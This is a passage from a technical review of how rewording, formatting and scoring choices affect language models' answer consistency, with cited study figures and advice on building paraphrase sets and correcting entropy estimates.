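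Sharpening alone would not change which answer is most likely under each wording, because multiplying log-odds by a positive number leaves their sign unchanged. It therefore can't explain why some post-trained models change their answers more often under greedy decoding. In Kang and colleagues' tests with four worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave inconsistent answers to 10% of science questions before instruction tuning and 84% after, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 61%. Something other than sharpening must have caused this, and the effect depended on the prompt, because the tuned model was inconsistent on only 9% of the questions without the worked examples. Cox and colleagues, who sampled answers to paraphrases instead, also found the chat version of Llama 2 more sensitive than the base version.

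Low temperature magnifies the effect of wording because sampling divides the log-odds by the temperature. At temperature 0.5, the log-odds in the illustration double to 9 and −7, so the model gives opposite answers under the two wordings, each more than 99.9% of the time. For answers longer than one token, the scaling isn't exact, because temperature acts on each token in turn.

### Looking for the cause inside the network

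Most research on rewording compares only a model's answers. Kang and colleagues also examined its internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They tested seven models on five datasets with greedy decoding. They made eight versions of each prompt, with identical content, by varying the space before labels such as "Question", the capitalisation of those labels, and the space after the colon. GPT-4o changed its answer in at least one version for 7% of commonsense questions and 18% of legal ones.

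Three volunteers answered true/false questions in the same eight layouts. One gave inconsistent answers to 0% of the questions and another to 1.3%. The third did so on 16.3%, but also on 23.8% when they saw one layout eight times, so lapses of attention are a more likely explanation than the layout.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a simple classifier could identify a prompt's layout with over 99% accuracy from just four numbers summarising the final layer's state. This isn't a fault in itself, because a model may need to know how a prompt is laid out. But layouts whose states were further apart also got different answers more often. In the most predictive layer, the rank correlation between distance and agreement was between −0.31 and −0.64, depending on the dataset and style of prompt. Kang and colleagues conclude that form and meaning are intertwined inside the model, chiefly in its middle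 layers.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The correlations look stronger because they come from the best of 32 layers, picked after seeing the results. The averages over all layers range from −0.11 to −0.46. The best layer was outside the middle range of 10 to 18 in 6 of the 17 combinations of dataset and prompt style, and twice it was layer 29. Layouts that differed in more details had both more distant states and less agreement, so the change in layout could have moved the states and altered the answer separately. To show that the states are responsible, a researcher would have to change them directly and see whether the answer changes.

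*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, although it used words with two meanings instead of paraphrases. The model's final-layer states for two contexts looked similar, but when the researchers inserted the state from one context into the model's processing of the other, the predictions from the first context carried over. States that are close together can therefore lead to very different predictions, so the distance between them is a poor guide to what a rewording will do.

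*Hallucination-R1* (2026) places the split later in the network than Kang and colleagues do. The researchers take examples where a paraphrase changes a correct answer to a wrong one and compare the model's preference between the two answers layer by layer. For one question whose answer was "Greek", one paraphrase led to "film" and another to "English". The preferences under the original and the paraphrases were similar in the early and middle layers and separated in the later ones. Both studies could be right, because a difference in the middle layers may not show up as a preference for an answer until later. But these examples were selected, and they too show only an association.

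Even on a very simple task, the cause of a model's answer can differ between wordings. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on a counting task in five phrasings. The correct answer was 10. The model answered 10 for two phrasings, 8 for two others and 14 for the original. The researchers then read off the top-ranked number just before a late layer that they had linked to the error. It was 10 both for the original phrasing and for one that the model answered correctly, so the top-ranked number at that point didn't determine the final answer. The researchers found no single mechanism that covered all five phrasings, so they report the values for each one separately.

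Confident reversals may also be too rare in some models to study unless researchers collect them deliberately. MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images, gave different answers to only 0.16% of the pairs in a standard set of paraphrases. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore assembled pairs with opposite yes/no answers and accepted them as paraphrases if a similarity score exceeded 0.95. Two medical questions can share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning, so selecting for opposite answers risks collecting pairs that aren't equivalent. Kang and colleagues' results also suggest that confident reversals are not typical. Confidence and consistency had a correlation of at least 0.30 in 13 of their 17 settings for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the model tended to change its answer on questions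 where it was less confident.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning removes the effect

Kang and colleagues compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning in five models on four datasets. Inconsistency was higher with reasoning in 19 of the 20 comparisons, although reasoning might be expected to help because it gives a model more chances to recover a problem's meaning. The table gives the share of questions with inconsistent answers for three of the models.

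| Model | Commonsense: direct / reasoning | True or false: direct / reasoning | Law: direct / reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% / 25% | 10% / 26% | 29% / 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 4% / 12% | 2% / 14% | 5% / 36% |
| GPT-4o | 7% / 8% | 6% / 5% | 18% / 26% |

A small model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was inconsistent on 48% to 87% of the questions in these three datasets.

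Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. When two options are almost equally likely at some point in a long chain of reasoning, a small change in the prompt can change which one the model picks, even if the layout doesn't favour either answer. Taking the majority answer from ten samples averages out some of this noise. It cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's inconsistency on arithmetic problems from 75% to 52%, but for direct answers to commonsense questions, inconsistency rose from 10% to 14%.

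Newer models answer more consistently, although the evidence is limited. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased dilemmas, with and without reasoning. Every model gave matching answers to at least nine pairs in both modes. Two dropped from ten to nine with reasoning on, but with so few pairs this could easily be chance. Faghih and colleagues found that longer reasoning made answers more consistent, but not completely consistent.

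A model might also settle early on one reading of a question and then produce reasoning that supports it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealised version of this called "hypothesis lock-in". The model draws a first hypothesis from the question, and every later token depends on it, so text that contradicts the hypothesis becomes unlikely. If the wording influences the first hypothesis, that influence will persist through the reasoning to the answer.

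Lock-in would also make a model look more certain than it is. Suppose the first hypothesis is "yes" in 60% of runs under one wording and 40% under the other, and the model never abandons it. The answers split the same way, so the disagreement between wordings is only 0.03 bits. But at the end of any single run, the probability of "yes" will be close to 0 or 1. To measure uncertainty under one wording, a tester has to sample the reasoning repeatedly, not just the final answer.

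Several studies find that models settle on an answer early on some tasks. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer at once. With the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. For about half of the multiple-choice questions, the model gave the same answer before any reasoning as it did at the end. Settling early can also preserve mistakes. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a model that answers questions about images had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8% of its errors.

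In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with three reasoning models and found that confidence in the final answer usually jumps in a single sentence. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Google's Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers before the jump in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after the jump. Phrases that express doubt or recheck the result were common after the jump, so a reader can't tell from the text that the answer is already fixed. These figures exclude problems that the models got right without reasoning.

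Experiments that alter a model's internal states suggest that its reasoning can justify a choice it has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from these states whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the states towards the other decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. Rewording a prompt could have the same effect if it shifted the same states, but the experiment did not test this.

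Models don't always commit to an answer early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small models after the first step of school arithmetic problems, when they could answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that answers to calculations usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end.

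Studies that infer commitment from internal states alone need extra care, because a classifier that seems to detect a decision may be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained classifiers on a model's state just before it mentioned a wrong candidate. The classifiers identified the candidate it was about to write 97% of the time, but its final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. In a different set-up, with a reasoning model and multiple-choice questions, the final answer was easier to identify than the candidate about to be written.

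None of these studies of commitment reworded the questions, so it is still an inference that wording affects the first guess, which then affects the final answer. A study could test this by making the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning, as Datta and colleagues did, but under several equivalent wordings. If the answers differ before the reasoning starts and stay different, the reasoning has preserved an effect of wording. If they start out the same and differ later, the difference arose during the reasoning, and repeated runs of each wording would show whether it was more than chance.

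## Writing equivalent wordings and checking their meaning

To measure semantic consistency, a tester needs a set of wordings that ask for the same thing. If one asks for something slightly different, a model that answers every wording correctly will look inconsistent. Building the set takes six steps: decide which wordings the conclusion will cover, generate candidates, remove near-copies, check that the rest are equivalent, balance the order of any answer options, and set how much each wording counts. The study of 13 models by Faghih and colleagues is a good example because it describes most of these steps and reports enough numbers for readers to check them.

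### Which wordings the conclusion is about

A claim that a model is consistent always refers to some population of wordings. A company whose customers type freely needs wordings like theirs, including careless ones. Someone comparing models on a benchmark may only want to know whether the scores depend on the benchmark's phrasing.

Faghih and colleagues tested fluent English paraphrases of benchmark questions. They argue that real users vary their language more, so their results are a lower bound on the inconsistency users would meet. This is plausible because a language model that writes paraphrases may standardise the language and make the questions easier, as Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *Brittlebench*. But it is not guaranteed, because real users may mostly use one or two common phrasings, and any faulty paraphrase in the set inflates the measured inconsistency.

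The population also determines which kinds of change belong in the set. All the changes below alter the wording in the broad sense, but a tester should score each kind separately because they can change an answer for different reasons.

| Kind of change | Example | Same correct answer as "Did Seinfeld premiere on NBC?" |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Did Seinfeld originally air on NBC?" | Yes |
| Format | The same words after the label "Question:" | Yes |
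| Typos | "Did Seinfled premeire on NBC?" | Yes, if still readable |
| Added text | "You are a television historian. Did Seinfeld premiere on NBC?" | Yes, unless the addition changes the request |
| Negation | "Is it false that Seinfeld premiered on NBC?" | No, the opposite |

When Romanou and colleagues added typos and split or merged words in programming tasks, models copied the damaged words into their code, which then failed to run even where the logic was right. The success rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, but this drop is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the task.

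Negated questions aren't equivalent to the originals, and models have particular trouble with them. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, gave six models questions with several candidate answers and asked either which were correct or which were incorrect. One question asked for the largest whole number n for which 101n² is at most 10,000. GPT-4 chose 9, the right answer, when asked for the correct options, but also listed 9 when asked for the incorrect ones.

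The inconsistency score ranges from 0, when the two replies imply the same correct answers, to 100. It averaged 40 for GPT-4 and 80 for Llama-3-8B. The models with high scores were not generally the ones whose answers varied most across paraphrases or repeated runs. Across the six models, the score correlated at 0.67 with errors on a separate test of negation. A tester who mixes negated questions with paraphrases would therefore partly measure how well the model handles negation.

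### Generating candidates and removing near-copies

Faghih and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases without changing the meaning. Each request included a hint, either a structural change, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1-mini itself, and it changed its answers less often than the other three OpenAI models on three of the four datasets. It may have had an advantage on questions it had phrased itself. Its result on the factual benchmark SimpleQA could also be explained by its low accuracy, since it got 80% of the original questions wrong and the researchers did not count a switch from one wrong answer to another as a change. A tester can rule out an advantage from self-phrased questions by using a writer that isn't being tested.

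The next step is to remove near-copies, which make a model look more consistent than it is and give extra weight to one phrasing. Faghih and colleagues divided the number of words a paraphrase shared with the original by the number of words in the shorter text, and kept the paraphrase only if the result was below 0.8. The two *Seinfeld* questions share four words and the shorter has five, so their overlap is exactly 0.8 and the filter would reject the pair. "Was NBC the network on which Seinfeld premiered?" shares three of the five words, so it would pass.

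This limit discards many pairs of short questions that differ only in the verb, even though such pairs are a clean test of whether the verb matters. A tester interested in single-word effects should keep them and score them separately.

### Checking that the wordings are equivalent

Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that failed either of two automatic checks. In the first, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the original question and the paraphrase asked for the same thing and could replace each other. In the second, a smaller model estimated whether each text implied the other, with a threshold of 0.75 in each direction. Testing both directions matters because a paraphrase that drops a detail may follow from the original without implying it.

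Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. Even a low error rate can affect many questions when each has several paraphrases. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, agreement was 92.4% and the average question had 8.4 paraphrases. If every disagreement was a faulty paraphrase and the faults fell at random, about half the questions would have at least one.

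The accuracy figures for GSM8K suggest that faulty paraphrases affected the results. The 13 models ranged from 63% to 95% accuracy on the original wordings, but each lost 3 to 6 points on average when the researchers paraphrased the questions. We would expect such different models to show a similar loss if some paraphrases had become unanswerable. Taking the most common result across each question's paraphrases removed most of the loss. GPT-4.1, for example, lost 4.3 points on average but only 0.4 by majority vote.

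As a further check, Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised agreement with the human judges to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the result on the original wording differs from the majority result. It fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but barely changed for the weaker models. The overall pattern held, and the researchers conclude that stricter checking leaves their findings intact, but it removed between a third and a half of the measured inconsistency for these two strong models.

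Romanou and colleagues consider a changed question equivalent to the original if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. Checking only the answer would not be enough, because "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 3 + 1?" are different questions with the same answer. The second condition matters most for yes/no questions, which often share an answer even when they are unrelated.

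Looking at how models answer paraphrases is a poor substitute for checking that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) generated five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions but did not check them by hand. As evidence of the paraphrases' quality, they note that the number of different answers to a question rose steadily as they added paraphrases. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce that number, so it would also rise with bad paraphrases.

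When there are too many paraphrases to check by hand, the most useful ones to read are those that changed the model's answer. If readers see these mixed with paraphrases that didn't change the answer, and aren't told which are which, they can't judge the first group more harshly.

### Balancing the order of options

In multiple-choice tests, option order can affect answers as much as phrasing can. Lunardi and colleagues kept the order fixed to isolate the effect of rewording, but this makes a model that always picks the same position look perfectly consistent.

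Some of the models that Lunardi and colleagues tested may have always chosen the same option number, whatever the question. Six of the 34 had nearly the same accuracy as one another on every benchmark, such as 22% on one and 27% on another, as we would expect if they did this. Among smaller models, the less accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of −0.51, which the researchers could not fully explain. Models that always pick the same option would help to produce that correlation.

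A tester can prevent this by rotating the options. Four rotations of a four-option question put each option in each position once. Every wording should appear with every rotation, so eight wordings need 32 prompts. If each wording had its own order, the tester could not tell whether the phrasing or the order had changed the answer. The tester also has to compare the content of the chosen options, because each letter labels a different option in each rotation.

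### Fixing the weights

The tester has to choose how much each wording counts, and weighting them all equally is also a choice. For example, suppose there are ten wordings of the *Seinfeld* question. Eight use "premiere" and get "yes" 95% of the time, and two use "air" and get "no" 95% of the time. Weighting every wording equally gives a between-wording disagreement of 0.49 bits, while weighting the two verbs equally gives 0.71 bits. The first result depends on how many candidates with each verb passed the filters.

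Using only a benchmark's original phrasing gives every other phrasing a weight of zero. Lunardi and colleagues compared this with choosing one of six wordings at random for each question, and repeated the random selection 1,000 times to get a range of accuracies. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original phrasing than on the typical random selection.

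When a study combines different kinds of change, the weight given to each has a large effect on the result. Romanou and colleagues report that changes to the prompt account for roughly half the variance in correctness for most open-weight models. Only three of their 15 kinds of change were paraphrases. The others included typos, extra quotation marks and added personas, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of rewording alone.

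The weights should match the population that the tester chose at the start. If there are records of real questions, the frequency of each phrasing is a natural weight. Without such records, the tester can use equal weights and report whether another reasonable choice would change the conclusion. Either way, the tester should fix the weights before seeing the answers, to avoid picking weights that make the model look better or worse.

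### What Faghih and colleagues found

Faghih and colleagues took factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and mathematics questions from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The models answered in free text, using greedy decoding. Four of the 13 models also graded the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across the paraphrases. Although overall accuracy was nearly the same, the original grade differed from the majority grade for 13.9% of questions, and 29.7% of the sets of paraphrases had conflicting grades.

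The changes almost cancelled out. Of 1,040 graded questions, the model got about 398 right in the original wording. By majority vote, it lost about 45 of those and gained about 46 others. Roughly 54 more questions moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy. The effect was more extreme for Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was the same either way but 23.1% of the grades changed.

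The 29.7% figure needs more caution than the 13.9% because a single faulty paraphrase can create a conflict but will rarely change a majority. The chance of a conflict also grows with the number of wordings. If a model gave a stray answer to 2% of wordings at random, about 10% of sets of five wordings would have a conflict, and about 18% of sets of ten. An appendix to the paper also gives a conflict rate of 33.9% for questions GPT-4.1 originally got right and 42.1% for the rest. These rates can't average to 29.7%, so the two sets of figures must come from different counts.

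Grading answers only as right or wrong also misses some changes, because two different wrong answers count as agreement. For Llama-3-8B on MATH-500, two randomly chosen wordings of a problem led to different grades 11% of the time but different numerical answers 45% of the time. A study of semantic consistency should therefore compare the answers themselves, grouped by meaning, as well as their correctness.

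GPT-4.1 was right under every wording for 25.0% of SimpleQA questions and under at least one wording for 49.2%. Faghih and colleagues treat the higher figure as a measure of latent knowledge, since a random guess at a free-text answer is unlikely to be right. This figure motivates their proposal that models paraphrase a question before answering. But a model that has narrowed the answer to three candidates may pick a different one under each wording, and would then often be right at least once without knowing which candidate was correct.

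### Model size and reasoning

The researchers tested six sizes of Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off and on. The table shows the mismatch rates.

| Parameters | SimpleQA: off / on | TruthfulQA: off / on | GSM8K: off / on | MATH-500: off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% / 28.4% | 21.9% / 20.0% | 17.7% / 12.5% | 23.3% / 11.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% / 13.7% | 23.1% / 17.7% | 11.4% / 7.2% | 11.9% / 1.6% |
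| 4 billion | 20.3% / 18.8% | 19.0% / 10.9% | 5.7% / 3.8% | 7.3% / 3.0% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% / 20.2% | 15.7% / 8.0% | 4.8% / 2.8% | 8.4% / 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% / 19.2% | 11.7% / 9.9% | 3.3% / 3.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% / 20.5% | 13.7% / 9.5% | 4.1% / 3.1% | 6.2% / 2.1% |

Larger models were generally more consistent, especially in mathematics, partly because they were more accurate. A model that is nearly always right can seldom change grade between wordings. Size helped much less on SimpleQA, where no Qwen3 model exceeded 5% accuracy. The smallest model's low rate of 9.1% there is misleading because it declined to answer 90% of the questions.

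Reasoning increased mismatches for four of the six model sizes on SimpleQA, but it reduced them in all 18 comparisons on the other three datasets. This may be because a model can work out a sum by reasoning but not an obscure fact it never learned. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers dropped answers on which the graders disagreed, which removed different numbers of questions in the two modes. For the 8-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, 382 questions remained with reasoning off and 262 with it on.

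Romanou and colleagues found that written reasoning helped less when they added typos, deleted common words or inserted extra spaces. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points of accuracy without reasoning and 2.4 points with it.

### What greedy decoding hides

Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes sampling noise but also hides how probable each answer was. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 52% under one wording and 48% under another, while a second model gives it 95% and 5%. Both models switch from "yes" to "no" under greedy decoding, but the between-wording disagreement is 0.001 bits for the first and 0.71 bits for the second.

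The study therefore shows that wording can change a model's answer, but it does not show that the model was certain under each wording. Many of the changed answers may come from questions where the model was nearly undecided. This is especially likely on SimpleQA, where even GPT-4.1 was wrong or gave no answer more than 60% of the time. Greedy decoding also does not reveal shifts in probability that leave the top answer unchanged.

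Some changes in output may not come from the wording, since repeated greedy runs of the same prompt don't always match. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they describe their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. A suitable control is to run the original wording as many times as there are paraphrases and calculate the mismatch rate in the same way. Only the excess over that rate is evidence that wording matters.

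To find out whether a model is certain yet sensitive to phrasing, the tester also needs the model's output distribution for each wording, from token probabilities or repeated samples.

### Why average accuracy can stay the same

Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy only slightly, while other changes lowered it much more. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.

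| Model | Typos, spacing and deleted words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, all three kinds of paraphrase actually raised accuracy, by 2 to 3 points.

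GPT-5 is the exception, but its 5.7-point loss is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 0.7 to 12.4 points) because the loss varied widely between benchmarks. GPT-5 also lost about 4 points when the researchers added spaces around punctuation, and about the same when they added a persona. Similar losses from such different changes may have a common cause unrelated to paraphrasing.

These small losses are compatible with the frequent changes that Faghih and colleagues found. The change in average accuracy is the number of correct answers gained minus the number lost, while a mismatch rate adds the two together. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% on the original questions and 78.3% on the most harmful type of paraphrase. Those averages would be possible whether 0.4% or 43% of questions had changed between right and wrong.

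The question format may explain some of the difference, since fixed options leave a model fewer ways to vary its answer. But in the tests by Lunardi and colleagues, which also used multiple-choice questions, models still gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions on average across six wordings. The models' ranking stayed almost the same after paraphrasing, so a benchmark can be reliable for comparing models even if a model's answers to individual questions change with the wording.

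The main models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not apply to models released in 2026. The test of moral dilemmas described earlier included newer models, but its ten pairs of paraphrases are too few to show whether those models have become more consistent on factual questions.

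## Sampling answers and choosing a confidence measure

A tester usually estimates a model's output distribution for each wording of a question by asking it several times, grouping the answers by meaning and counting the answers in each group. Mistakes in any of these steps can make a model appear sensitive to wording when it isn't.

### Collecting the answers

Each sample should come from a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answers. Every wording needs the same settings and, ideally, the same number of samples. Temperature is the most important setting. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) drew five answers per prompt at temperature 0.7 from four OpenAI and Anthropic models. That temperature would change the *Seinfeld* model's 95/5 split to 98.5/1.5. Its within-wording uncertainty would fall from 0.29 bits to 0.11, and its between-wording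 disagreement would rise from 0.71 bits to 0.89. Temperature 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but a tester who wants to know what users will see should use the product's temperature.

With five samples and two possible answers, the measured entropy can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits, so the estimate is coarse. Five matching answers are also weak evidence of certainty, because a model that gives another answer 20% of the time will still produce them in about a third of such tests.

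The tester also needs a rule for refusals. Suppose a model always says "yes" to wording A, but says "yes" to wording B only half the time and refuses the other half. If the tester counts refusals as answers, disagreement is 0.31 bits; if the tester drops them, it is zero. The first figure measures whether users get the same response, and the second measures whether the model changes its answer when it gives one. It is best to report both, with the refusal rate for each wording.

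A refusal is different from a reply that the tester's software can't read. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of models that evaluate text, recorded the two separately. On one task, a Claude Sonnet model refused 25% of the time and gave unreadable replies 22% of the time. Unreadable replies may come from a faulty parser or from a length limit that cuts the model off before it answers, so the tester should try to fix these problems before counting anything.

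### Grouping answers by meaning

String rules are enough to match answers that have a fixed form. Arana and colleagues extracted the final number or option letter from each reply and treated 26 and 26.00 as the same. For free text, the tester can use an entailment model to check whether each answer implies the other, or prompt a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

Grouping errors matter most when they depend on the question's wording. Suppose a model always gives the right network for *Seinfeld*, but replies "NBC" to one wording and "the National Broadcasting Company" to another. Treating only identical strings as the same answer would give 0 bits of within-wording uncertainty and 1 bit of disagreement, the same result as for a model that is certain but changes its answer with the wording. If the model instead used the long name 10% of the time under both wordings,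 the same rule would add 0.47 bits of within-wording uncertainty and no disagreement.

Grouping can also put answers with different meanings together. For example, marking answers only as right or wrong puts all the wrong ones in one group. A quick check for both errors is to read one answer from each large group for the questions with the most disagreement, then read several answers to some questions with no disagreement.

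Models can group short factual answers fairly well. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to group answers and had two people review a sample of its groupings. One approved 97.5% and the other 96.5%, while GPT-5.5 approved 90.5%. These figures may overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, because approving a grouping is easier than producing one independently.

### How much reported sensitivity comes from scoring

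In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and greedy decoding. For multiple-choice questions, they compared two scoring methods. The traditional method ignores the model's written reply and picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability. In the other, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read the reply and judged whether it matched the correct answer.

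Under the traditional method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The templates asked for answers in different forms, such as "Option B" or a full sentence, and some numbered the options instead of lettering them. Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 25%, which suggests that under some templates the traditional method failed to detect the model's answer at all.

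Scoring also affected comparisons between models. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 with the traditional method to 0.92 with a model judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the traditional method already recognised equivalent expressions, and rankings were almost equally stable under both methods. The problem is therefore crude matching, and a tester with good string rules may not need a model judge.

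This is strong evidence that scoring can create apparent sensitivity, but it doesn't show that models answer consistently, because the standard deviation of accuracy misses changes that cancel out. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were either all correct or all incorrect for only 73% of questions. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge but 52% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

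With 12 templates, random changes in just 2.6% of the marks could produce the remaining 27%, so it doesn't mean that templates had a large effect on each answer. But the 73% may overstate consistency, because switches between wrong answers don't affect it. This probably helps to explain the 88% on SimpleQA, where the students marked answers from GPT-4.1-mini, a model that got most of these questions wrong in the study by Faghih and colleagues.

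The templates also left the questions unchanged. On SimpleQA, for example, they only added sentences such as "Channel your inner detective" before the question. Faghih and colleagues reworded the SimpleQA questions themselves and found frequent changes in the grades GPT-4.1's answers received. Models did the grading, so rigid matching can't explain those changes.

Bellibatlu and colleagues respond to Hua and colleagues by measuring how sensitive the judges are to wording. They gave 25 judge models 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions. In one pair, the first instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second asked whether it was "accurate". They also repeated each instruction unchanged, and subtracted the judge's agreement across these repeats from its agreement across wordings. The table shows the average loss of agreement from rewording, in percentage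 points.

| Task | Loss of agreement |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Judging whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Only the first two losses clearly exceeded the researchers' 2-point threshold after they accounted for similarities between models from the same company. Some judges were perfectly consistent when an instruction was repeated but changed their verdicts when it was reworded. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the same coherence rating every time the researchers repeated an instruction, but only 66.8% of the time when they reworded it. Newer models were also less consistent after rewording. For Claude Opus 4.7, agreement on coherence fell from 91.6% to 73.6%.

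These results don't refute Hua and colleagues, because comparing a reply with a correct answer is much easier than rating coherence, and two different judges gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge. Nobody independently checked that the JudgeSense instructions were equivalent, and "factually correct" may set a slightly different standard from "accurate". *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) has similar limits. Under two prompts, one of its judges kept the same majority preference for eight of ten questions and the other for seven, but one prompt also asked for step-by-step work. The safest approach is to use one fixed instruction for the judge and check a sample of its decisions with a second instruction and by hand.

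### How small samples create false disagreement

Small samples make a model look more certain than it is. If a model says "yes" half the time, its true entropy is 1 bit. But five answers can't split evenly, and one time in 16 they will all match. Averaging over every possible outcome gives

(2/32 × 0) + (10/32 × 0.72) + (20/32 × 0.97) = 0.83 bits

The pool has more answers than any single wording, so its estimated entropy is closer to the true value. With six wordings there are 30 answers, and the expected pooled entropy is 0.98 bits. Subtracting the 0.83 bits expected for each wording leaves 0.14 bits of apparent disagreement (calculated before rounding), even though the model's answer distribution is the same for all six wordings.

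| Samples per wording | 50/50 model: measured entropy (true value 1) | 50/50 model: false disagreement | 95/5 model: measured entropy (true value 0.29) | 95/5 model: false disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The bias lowers estimated within-wording uncertainty and raises estimated disagreement between wordings, so it makes every model look more certain and more sensitive to wording. The bias is worse for the between-wording share. For example, with five samples per wording, a model that says "yes" 95% of the time to all six wordings would have an expected pooled entropy of 0.26 bits, and about 35% of that would seem to come from the wording.

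A standard remedy, the Miller-Madow correction, adds

(K − 1) / (2m ln 2) bits

to each measured entropy, where K is the number of possible answers and m is the number of samples behind that entropy. With two answers, this adds 0.14 bits to the entropy for each wording and 0.02 to the entropy of the pool. False disagreement for the 50/50 model falls from 0.14 bits to 0.02. But the correction assumes that the model sometimes gives every possible answer. For a model that always says "yes", it would turn a correct entropy of 0 into 0.14 and make the disagreement negative. Counting only the answers that appear in the sample avoids this, but then the correction removes little of the bias for a 95/5 model.

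Shuffling works better here. The tester pools all the answers to a question, randomly reassigns them to the wordings, and recalculates the disagreement. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much disagreement would arise if wording had no effect. The average disagreement across shuffles estimates the bias, and the share of shuffles with at least as much disagreement as the real data is a p-value.

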